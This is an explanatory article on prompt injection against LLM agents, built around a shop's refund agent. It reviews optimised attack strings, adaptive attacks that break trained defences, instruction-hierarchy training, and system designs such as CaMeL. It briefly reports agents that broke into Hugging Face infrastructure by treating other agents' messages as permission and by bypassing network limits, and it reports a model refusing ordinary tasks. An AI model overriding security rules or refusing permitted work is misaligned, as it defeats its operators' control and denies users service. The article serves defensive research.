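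GPT-5 also tended to ask for more details before acting, even when the planted text told it not to. Chen and colleagues saw this in Claude Haiku 4.5 too. Such a question can stop an indirect attack because it goes to the user, not the author of the planted text. It would protect the shop less well from a dishonest customer, who could answer it.

### What could bring them back

Better search algorithms are one reason to think that optimised strings do threaten these agents. In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote search algorithms and developed them on smaller models. When used against a different, 70-billion-weight model trained to resist prompt injection, the algorithms made it print a chosen word in every test, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. In a second experiment, the agents targeted an open OpenAI model that companies can use to filter unsafe messages. They developed their algorithm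 on one dangerous request. The strings it found then got up to 80% of 40 new requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

Neither task involved a tool call, and both required access to the target's weights. For that reason, the researchers see limited potential for serious misuse. The filter result still matters because a company could run a closed model behind an open filter, and attackers could use the filter's weights to search for strings that get past it.

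Attackers may also use suffixes that fall between gibberish and prose. In a method called AutoInject, Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to write suffixes for a plain command, rewarding it when the agent carried out the command. Nearly all early suffixes fail and get no reward, so a second language model compares each new suffix with the best so far and judges which is closer to working. The attacker doesn't need the agent's model weights, but does need up to 260 tries per task pair and a way to see whether the command succeeded.

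| Target model | Best handwritten template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

The comparison somewhat favours AutoInject, because it got 260 tries to improve its suffixes and the templates did not. The reward also depended partly on whether the agent finished the user's own task, which an outside attacker often can't observe. Still, the results show that search can find effective suffixes for a closed model from its behaviour alone.

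One odd, repetitive token pattern in the suffixes compromised up to 70 task pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers traced it to the examples they had given the model that wrote the suffixes, not to a token-by-token search.

The transfer results for AutoInject are harder to interpret. Suffixes trained on GPT-5-nano succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash across eight varied task pairs, but only 1.7% of the time on 16 banking tasks that shared one attacker goal. Both sets are small, so the choice of tasks can greatly change how serious the threat from transfer appears.

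The search objective may also contribute to poor transfer. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) found that GCG strings transferred poorly even to much weaker models, and that removing some of the constraints on the search improved transfer to both open and closed models. If the usual objective steers the search towards strings that suit only one model, better search methods could raise transfer rates without any change in the models under attack.

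One practical advantage of token search over plain-language search is that it doesn't need a model willing to write attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write them, refusals and empty answers initially spoiled about 47% of the outcomes. Sometimes the model wrote an injection that included a warning not to trust it. The researchers reduced the share of spoiled outcomes to about 23%, but developers could train models to refuse such work more firmly. That training can't stop an attacker who has the weights from running GCG.

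Whether attackers can get the model's weights probably matters most for the shop. If it builds its agent on Qwen3-32B, anyone can download the same model and search for strings on it directly, so the poor transfer between families gives the shop no protection. A closed model derived from a published one would be in much the same position as LeChat in 2024. If someone stole and released a closed model's weights, every agent that used it would be open to direct search, and the model's developer couldn't withdraw the copies.

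### Newer models and real attacks

Developers report progress against prompt injection on models released since the middle of 2026. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described results similar to or better than Claude Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it reported. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than the other models in that comparison, so a model can become better at resisting prompt injection without becoming stricter with its user.

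PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in such findings, reports less reassuring results. In its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of long office tasks, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. All these tests measure prompt injection broadly, so a model could score well overall and still be unusually vulnerable to optimised tokens.

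Researchers at the Italian institute AI4I (2026) tested jailbreaks on two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers, encodings and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. The low success rate of fixed disguises suggests that developers have largely fixed the weakness that Wei and colleagues found in 2023, when Claude answered a harmful request in Base64. It doesn't show whether GCG strings would also fail, because GCG searches for any weakness that remains, while a cipher is the same for every model.

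All of this evidence, including the attack on LeChat, comes from tests by researchers and companies. It indicates what an attacker could do under given conditions, but not how often criminals use optimised strings. Confirming a real case would take some work, because odd text in an agent's log might come from a corrupted file or a badly converted document. An investigator would have to rerun the same model with the text, without it, and with random tokens of the same length to find out whether the string caused the tool call.

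## Can training make the instructions hold?

It takes training to change how a model behaves when other text contradicts the shop's refund rule, however carefully the shop words it. Training is a possible remedy under all three views of adversarial strings. If safety training missed some kinds of text, developers can add them, and if a model mistakes a stranger's words for the operator's, they can train it on cases where the two conflict. Developers have done a lot of this training since 2024, and it works very well on their own tests but much less well against attackers who know what defense they face.

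### Teaching a model whom to obey

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models are easy to hijack because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They proposed an early version of OpenAI's ranking, which covered only system, user and tool messages. A lower-ranked instruction is aligned if it fits the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a shop's agent to reply in Spanish. It is misaligned if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them, as when a customer orders the agent to issue a refund.

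To make aligned training examples, the researchers took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into parts and spread the parts across roles. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned examples, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If a courier's note ordered a refund, the model would be trained to give its ordinary answer about the parcel. When no such answer was possible, they trained it to refuse.

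This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust on the main tests, and up to 34% more robust to kinds of attack left out of training. Describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well. In two tests designed to provoke needless refusals, the trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. A customer who asks what the shop's agent is allowed to do might therefore be refused an answer. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful adversarial attacks would still work.

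OpenAI's later training set tries to control that cost. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a rule about sets of replies. Let B be the replies that higher-ranked roles still allow, and C the replies that satisfy the next role down. Then

new B = B ∩ C if at least one reply is in both, and B otherwise.

The shop's rule allows any reply that doesn't grant a refund. The customer's request for Spanish narrows these to replies in Spanish. None of them grants a refund, so a demand for one in a note has no effect.

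The training tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing valid JSON, so that failures come from the conflicting instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. A short program grades each reply, because a language model grader could be fooled. Other tasks penalise needless refusal, such as one that gives the model a password and states that it isn't confidential. A separate model without safety guardrails writes the conflicting messages. It tests each message on the current version of the model being trained and revises it within a fixed budget, so the attacks get harder to resist as the model improves.

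GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness on a fixed internal test of injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. But its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Leaving out the tasks that penalise refusal raised average robustness a little further, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on sensitive requests from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who reports only robustness would prefer the model trained without these tasks, even though customers probably wouldn't.

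The variety of conflicts in the training data also matters. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases in which two complete tasks compete. They built 9,544 such cases. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply puts the user's message inside tags without following it, just as the shop's agent should report a courier's note without obeying it.

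The researchers measured resistance as the ratio of performance with a conflict to performance without one. Training on the new cases alone raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 on Gemma 4 12B, with little change on ordinary tasks. In a few categories the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers count as over-defence. They did not test attacks designed against their trained models.

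In their motivating example, which involved no hostile customer or courier, OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Some of them had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

Other successors change what training rewards. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about which instruction ranks higher before they start the task. *HIPO* (2026) treats compliance with the system message as a constraint and makes the reply as useful to the user as possible within it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts instructions into five ranks and builds the severity of each violation into the training loss.

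### Reserved markers and paired replies

A narrower approach separates instructions from data and trains the model to obey only the instructions. In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues put reserved tokens between the two, and a filter removes any text from the data that could disrupt this format. They then trained models on examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct reply ignored it. If x is the whole input, the training loss is

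L = −log p(good reply | x).

On Llama, the success rate of every handwritten attack tested fell below 2%. The rate for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the plain-language search that Hofer and colleagues later used on agents, fell from 97% to 9%. The rate for GCG fell only from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) suggested in *SecAlign* that this weakness arises because the loss rewards the good reply without discouraging the bad one. In an image classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one lowers the other. A language model has countless possible replies, so raising the probability of a good one need not lower the probability of a particular bad one. Suppose the shop's agent gives one particular correct answer with probability 0.1% and calls the refund tool with probability 20%. Training could triple the first probability to 0.3% and leave the second at 20%.

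SecAlign therefore trains on pairs, with one reply to the real instruction and one to the injected instruction. It uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))]).

Here p₀ is a reply's probability before this training, p is its current probability, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the expression in brackets grows. In the shop's example, tripling the good reply's probability adds log 3, or 1.1, to that expression. Cutting the refund call's probability from 20% to 0.2% adds log 100, or 4.6, so making the refund call rarer now directly lowers the loss.

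*May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that SecAlign keeps StruQ's special markers and filter. The researchers trained it on two simple handwritten attacks, yet it stopped all the handwritten attacks they tested. It also kept success rates for optimised strings mostly below 10%, including for GCG with full access to the weights. Given these results, it was reasonable at that point to think that training had nearly solved the problem.

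### Marking every token

Reserved markers appear only at the start and end of a message, so the model has to keep track of the role for the tokens in between. According to the third view, the model infers the role of those tokens from the style of the text instead. Some designs therefore label every token with its role.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a different learned list of numbers to the embeddings of system, user and data tokens. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead. If the embedding of "refund" were just two numbers, (3, 1), a quarter turn would make it (−1, 3), so the word would enter the model as different numbers in the shop's rule and in the courier's note. The software applies the change according to the channel the text came through, so the courier can't undo it by choosing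 different words.

This gives the model information about the role at every token, but the model may not act on it. The model still has to learn from examples what the mark means, and later layers can mix the mark with cues from style. Edelman and colleagues noted that the inventors did not test forged markers.

### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attacks. Each attack method repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to find better ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

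Meta SecAlign, an improved version of SecAlign, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but an adaptive search got through 96% of the time. Against StruQ, an attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded in every case the researchers tried. Most of its attacks on trained defences imitated system-level instructions, as the third view would predict. The defended models had learned to ignore certain kinds of injected command, but apparently not to work out who a command came from.

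Prompt-based defences did no better. One repeats the user's task after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't forget the task. Fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step that the agent had to complete before the user's task. Reminding the model of the task does not stop this kind of attack and may even help it.

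Fixed test sets are misleading because attackers don't pick their texts at random from the set. A defence that blocks 99 of 100 known attacks scores 99%, but an attacker who finds the remaining one can use it every time. The sets are also small, and many defences are trained on attacks much like those in the test. In most of machine learning, a model that has overfitted to familiar cases is still useful on those cases, but an attacker has good reason to avoid them.

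OpenAI's results show the same gap within a single project. After training, GPT-5-Mini got its perfect score on a fixed set of injections. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the trained one on tasks from *IH-Challenge*, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. Fixed tests can also understate a defence's value. Adding a second model to monitor the trained model's replies brought little or no benefit on the fixed tests, but it clearly slowed the attacker's progress.

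Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks such as GCG still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, so stopping GCG is one of the weaker tests of a defence. Their gradient attack did, however, reach a 96% success rate against one defence that relies on an optimised prompt. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

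The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power and, in some tests, feedback that an outsider might not get, such as a detector's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the cost. The cost matters to the shop, because renting a cluster of processors for a week would cost an attacker far more than a £30 refund is worth.

Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond those 12 defences. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model with access only to the target's outputs, using 100 examples from one dataset. Across 13 benchmarks, they found that leading defences couldn't both resist the attacks and stay useful. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave attackers up to 10 rounds to revise a deceptive pop-up. The attacks succeeded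 about 92% of the time on average across 21 defence set-ups for web agents, though most of these set-ups relied on filters, guards or prompts rather than on training the agent.

### Attacking the training history

GCG's failure against SecAlign could mean that no working strings existed or that the search couldn't find them. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* separates these explanations by using the checkpoints that developers save during training. The researchers found a string that worked on the first checkpoint, which is easy to attack, then started the search on the next checkpoint from that string, and so on up to the finished model.

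The audit's success rates reached 100% on models trained with StruQ and 96% on models trained with SecAlign. Ordinary GCG had succeeded 6% of the time against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, and running it for as many steps as the audit used barely helped. Working strings therefore existed, and the earlier rates were low because the search had failed to find them. This is consistent with the judgement that gradient attacks are unreliable, but that unreliability protects a model only until someone finds a better starting point for the search.

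Outsiders don't have the checkpoints, but the researchers got a similar result using only the published weights of the original and defended models, succeeding in 18 of 20 cases. They also optimised one universal suffix on a SecAlign model, and it worked 63.9% of the time on a model that Meta had trained and released separately. The two models were closely related, though, and suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer to Meta's model at all. Hofer and colleagues found much the same with agents.

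Most of these attacks only had to make the model begin its reply with a chosen word. On a more varied set of 20 injected instructions, the audit succeeded 80% of the time, while ordinary GCG succeeded 15% of the time. Neither test required a tool call, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the shop would lose a refund.

### More attacks, weaker agents

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether collecting far more fixed attacks makes them better training material. They ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 simulated tasks and kept every successful injection. They then trained agents on each collection and tested them against three attacks not used in training.

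PISmith produced the larger collection, but agents trained on it were easier to hijack in three of four comparisons. The researchers also built a tool of their own, PIPETTE-Red, that earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy. The table gives the success rate of whichever unseen attack did best:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
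|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good replies | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of good replies | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The finding is easy to overstate. Each agent faced 40 task pairs, so one pair is worth 2.5 percentage points. In three of the rows, PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two pairs, which could easily be chance. Only the first row shows a large difference, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both agents in the comparison were trained, so it doesn't show that training left an agent worse off than no training.

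PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest of the three and produced the most resistant agents in every row, so size itself wasn't the problem. He and colleagues think the other two tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it in the wording or its statistics, so they can score well by rephrasing the same trick.

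To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. They scored how well that list explained attacks that were new to the tools. The score levelled off early or declined for RL-Hammer and PISmith, but kept rising to a much higher level for PIPETTE-Red. This supports their explanation, although the collections of attacks also differed in other ways.

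The rows for imitation look good partly because those agents did less. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious avoids paying the attacker but also fails to help the customer. After training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

The full PIPETTE method tries to avoid this. It trains the agent to check whether its planned tool calls serve the user's task, and it gives feedback on individual tokens. It scores a token by comparing how likely the agent is to write that token when told to ignore the injection and when told to obey it. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

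The researchers also tested the method on larger models, using a search that could revise its attack up to 248 times per task:

| Model | Original model | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | Already in the original model | 10.0% |

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to follow the instruction hierarchy, and the search still hijacked it in 37 of 40 tasks. PIPETTE's own figures are the most encouraging for training so far. But a model with only 4 billion weights wrote the attacks, and the researchers gave it no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. A stronger attack writer could succeed considerably more often, as it did in the tests by Hofer and colleagues. The tests by He and colleagues also left out gradient attacks, the kind that exposed SecAlign's weakness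 in the audit.

### A rate that stays low

An attack's success rate depends on how hard the attacker tried, so a single rate can't show that a defence works. Guo and colleagues report the number of attempts. They recruited 127 people to attack three versions of GPT-5-Mini on tasks from *IH-Challenge*, let them refine their attacks and paid bounties for success.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
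|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 46 tries for an even chance of succeeding against the original model, 173 after training, and 346 with the monitor added. The extra tries are a real obstacle to people typing by hand, but much less of one to a program that can send thousands of messages.

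A better result would be an attack success rate that levels off near zero as the number of attempts grows. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 may fit this pattern in the restricted coding environment, where every attempt failed, but not in the graphical interface, where the success rate kept rising with more attempts. Even 200 failures leave some doubt, because an attack with a 1.5% chance of success would fail 200 times about 5% of the time.

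The attacker's budget also includes computing power, knowledge of the defence and feedback from the target. A defence that withstands a thousand careless attempts can still fail against ten informed ones. For the shop, a convincing test would let attackers who know about the training revise their text for as long as they liked, and would count an attack as successful only if the shop paid a refund. It would also record how many ordinary questions about orders the agent still answers, because an agent that refuses every request would pay no refunds to attackers but would be no help to customers.

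## Can an agent be safe if its model can be steered?

Training makes a model harder to hijack, but determined attackers have kept finding text that works. Many security researchers therefore assume that some string will succeed and try to limit what the attacker gains from it. For example, a string might make the model call a shop's refund tool, but the shop loses no money if its payment software rejects the refund.

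*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares the model to a program running on a computer. An operating system checks each request a program makes to open a file, because the program might request files it shouldn't open. Similarly, a model could request any action, and separate software would decide whether to allow it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) argues that a system isn't secure if its security depends on the model not being hijacked.

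### Official views on a complete fix

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an article in which David C doubts that the problem can be completely fixed. He compares it to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

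Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the agent in the company's web browser. It compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommended systems that limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

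These judgements are unproven and might not hold for a different kind of model. But OpenAI had a commercial incentive to promise more about its own product, which makes its judgement more credible.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, was one of the first major designs to start from this assumption. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. A planning model decides which tools to use, and a quarantined model with no tools reads text from strangers so that the planning model never sees it.

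Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to email them the whereabouts of order 4417. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program, here in simplified form:

```
order  = look_up_order(4417)
answer = quarantined_model("Where is the parcel?", order.courier_note)
send_email(order.customer_email, answer)
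```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It looks up the order and stores the record as "order", without showing it to the planning model. It then gives the courier's note to the quarantined model. If the note contains an adversarial string, the string may well steer this model, but the model can only return text, which the interpreter stores as "answer".

The program has no line that pays a refund, and the courier's note can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it works equally well against gibberish, fluent prose and a good imitation of the shop's manager.

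A fixed program still leaves the attacker some influence over the data. If the customer had asked the agent to write to whatever address the note gave, a dishonest courier could have supplied their own. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's rules. One rule could forbid sending order details to an address that came from a courier.

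The attacker can also influence a choice that the program leaves open. If the plan is to refund the customer when the note reports damage, the courier can trigger a refund by reporting damage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. CaMeL's separation allows it because the refund was already in the plan.

### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents. Every agent ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the results show the effect of the separation alone. They tested each model on 949 attacks and, separately, on 97 ordinary tasks.

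| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, CaMeL lowered the model's completion rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

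Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If an ordinary agent reads in the courier's note that the parcel has gone back to a depot, it can look up the depot's opening hours. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that possibility. The planning model also needs to know the exact format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tool descriptions.

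The few attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In one case, the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to the agent that sends Slack messages. The Slack agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request, including the attacker's command. Once agents passed untrusted text separately from instructions, no attack succeeded on any model, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

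*AutoDojo* tested CaMeL with a single agent and attacks that adapted to the defence. No attack succeeded in the banking or Slack environments on any of the five models, but about 5% succeeded in the travel environment on one model. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

### When the customer is the attacker

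CaMeL's separation relies on trusting the user's request. The planning model has to read that request, so if the customer adds an adversarial string to it, the model may write a program that includes a refund. The interpreter would then run the program as written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) points out that fixing a plan in advance does not protect against injections in the user's own prompt. An honest customer may add such a string unknowingly by pasting in text from an attacker's website.

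The operator's rules still apply in this case, because the interpreter checks them at every tool call, regardless of who influenced the plan. A rule that blocks refunds in customer chats would stop the payment. So the rule, not the separation, protects the shop against a hostile customer.

For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest two simpler designs. In one, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the last order or the page for changing a password, and never sees their results. In the other, software deletes the customer's message once the model has used it. For example, if a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the agent into a large discount, the model turns the request into a database query, then writes its reply from the results with the customer's message no longer in its context.

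Another option is to have a second model check each tool call. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the checker receives the system instructions, the user's request and a summary of earlier steps, but no retrieved text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the request and whether the details match what the user specified. Handwritten attacks by the user succeeded 83% to 97% of the time without a defence and never with the checker. Across all the tests, the checker reduced completed tasks by an average of only 1.45%.

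That is a much smaller penalty than CaMeL's, but the protection is also less certain. The checker is also a language model that reads the customer's message, so a string in that message could be optimised to fool both models. Ying and colleagues excluded optimised strings from their tests.

### Limits that hold at the shop

David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The support agent should therefore be able to do only what the customer could do by logging in to the shop's website. The order-lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model. If a steered model then tried to look up a stranger's order, the database would return nothing.

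For refunds, the simplest limit is to take the refund tool away from the agent and leave it with the staff who need it. The agent could instead have a tool that only adds refund requests to a queue. If the shop later wants to automate small refunds, ordinary code can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and has not already been refunded, and that the money goes back to the original card. OpenAI compares this to the limits on a human support worker, whose employer expects some customers to lie and uses software to cap refunds.

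A cap also lets the shop calculate its worst case. Suppose the code allows one automatic refund of up to £10 per account, and 500 customers, each with one account, use the same string, which works every time. The shop can lose at most £5,000.

An employee has to approve larger refunds. OpenAI's browser agent asks its user to confirm purchases and emails, which helps when a web page is attacking the user, but a dishonest customer would confirm their own refund. Employees can also approve unsafe actions when they are tired or overloaded, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn. The shop should show them the original order record as well as the agent's summary, since a steered model could write a persuasive but misleading summary.

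Software can also check that the plan includes the approval step. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take, then test the map against rules such as "no refund before approval". The test runs before the agent calls any tool, so the planning model can try to repair a plan that fails.

All these limits depend on well-written rules. *AgentCap* (2026) gives agents narrow permissions that they can't forge, but it can't make up for a policy that allows too much. The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Such mistakes are easy to make. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which tests a network connection. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an instruction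 hidden in a file could make the agent use "ping" to leak passwords and keys.

### What a steered model can still do

None of these limits stops the agent from making false statements. A customer's string could make it promise a refund, as the car dealer's chatbot did, even if no money moves. A courier's string could make it tell an honest customer that a missing parcel has arrived. CaMeL has the same weakness, because a hijacked quarantined model can return a false answer and the interpreter will send it. The shop could have ordinary code write the sentences about refunds and delivery status, but the agent would then be less able to answer unusual questions.

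The agent can also disclose whatever is in its context. Tool permissions don't control which details the model puts into a call. In tests by Dong and colleagues, models still put protected customer details into permitted calls in 26.7% of trials under the strictest privacy instructions.

Dong and colleagues propose software that checks every field of a tool call against its purpose and destination. A written reply is harder to check, because the model can reword or encode a secret. Keeping secrets out of the context is safer. The lookup tool can return the delivery status without the home address, and the shop should assume that customers will eventually read any discount code in its system instructions.

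### The case for better models

Strict limits suit a shop whose agent does a few predictable things. Many people want agents for less predictable work, such as dealing with a full inbox, where nobody can list the right actions in advance. The agent may also have to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as those in a software manual. OpenAI notes that browser agents are useful because they are general, but that this also broadens the risk. It trains a model to find new attacks, then retrains the agent to resist them. One attack found this way made an agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

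*AutoDojo* shows that strict limits can reduce how many open-ended tasks an agent completes, by an amount that depends heavily on the kind of limit. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks with no defence. Two defences that restrict the agent to tool calls implied by the user's request cut this to 18.3% and 6.7%. With a third, ROPE, which was developed by an overlapping team and mainly restricts where sensitive values can come from, the agent still completed 43.3%.

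GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that benchmark CaMeL made it no safer and lowered its task completion rate by 13 percentage points. This seems to support relying on better models, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded, as they have against every leading model in large public tests. Better models also lose less performance under strict designs, because they write better plans. GPT-4.1's completion rate fell by 40 points under CaMeL, three times as much as GPT-5.5's.

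More capable models may also be better at getting around their limits. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first bypassed network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to gaps in the containment and argues that explicit rules at least let engineers find and close such gaps.

OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, though such a model may be too expensive for some uses. Even with such a model, the shop would have reason to keep its refund limits, just as it limits what its most trusted employees can pay out. These limits barely reduce the agent's usefulness, because the shop can list nearly everything a support agent needs to do. The developer of a general browser agent can't make such a list, and has to rely much more on the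 model.
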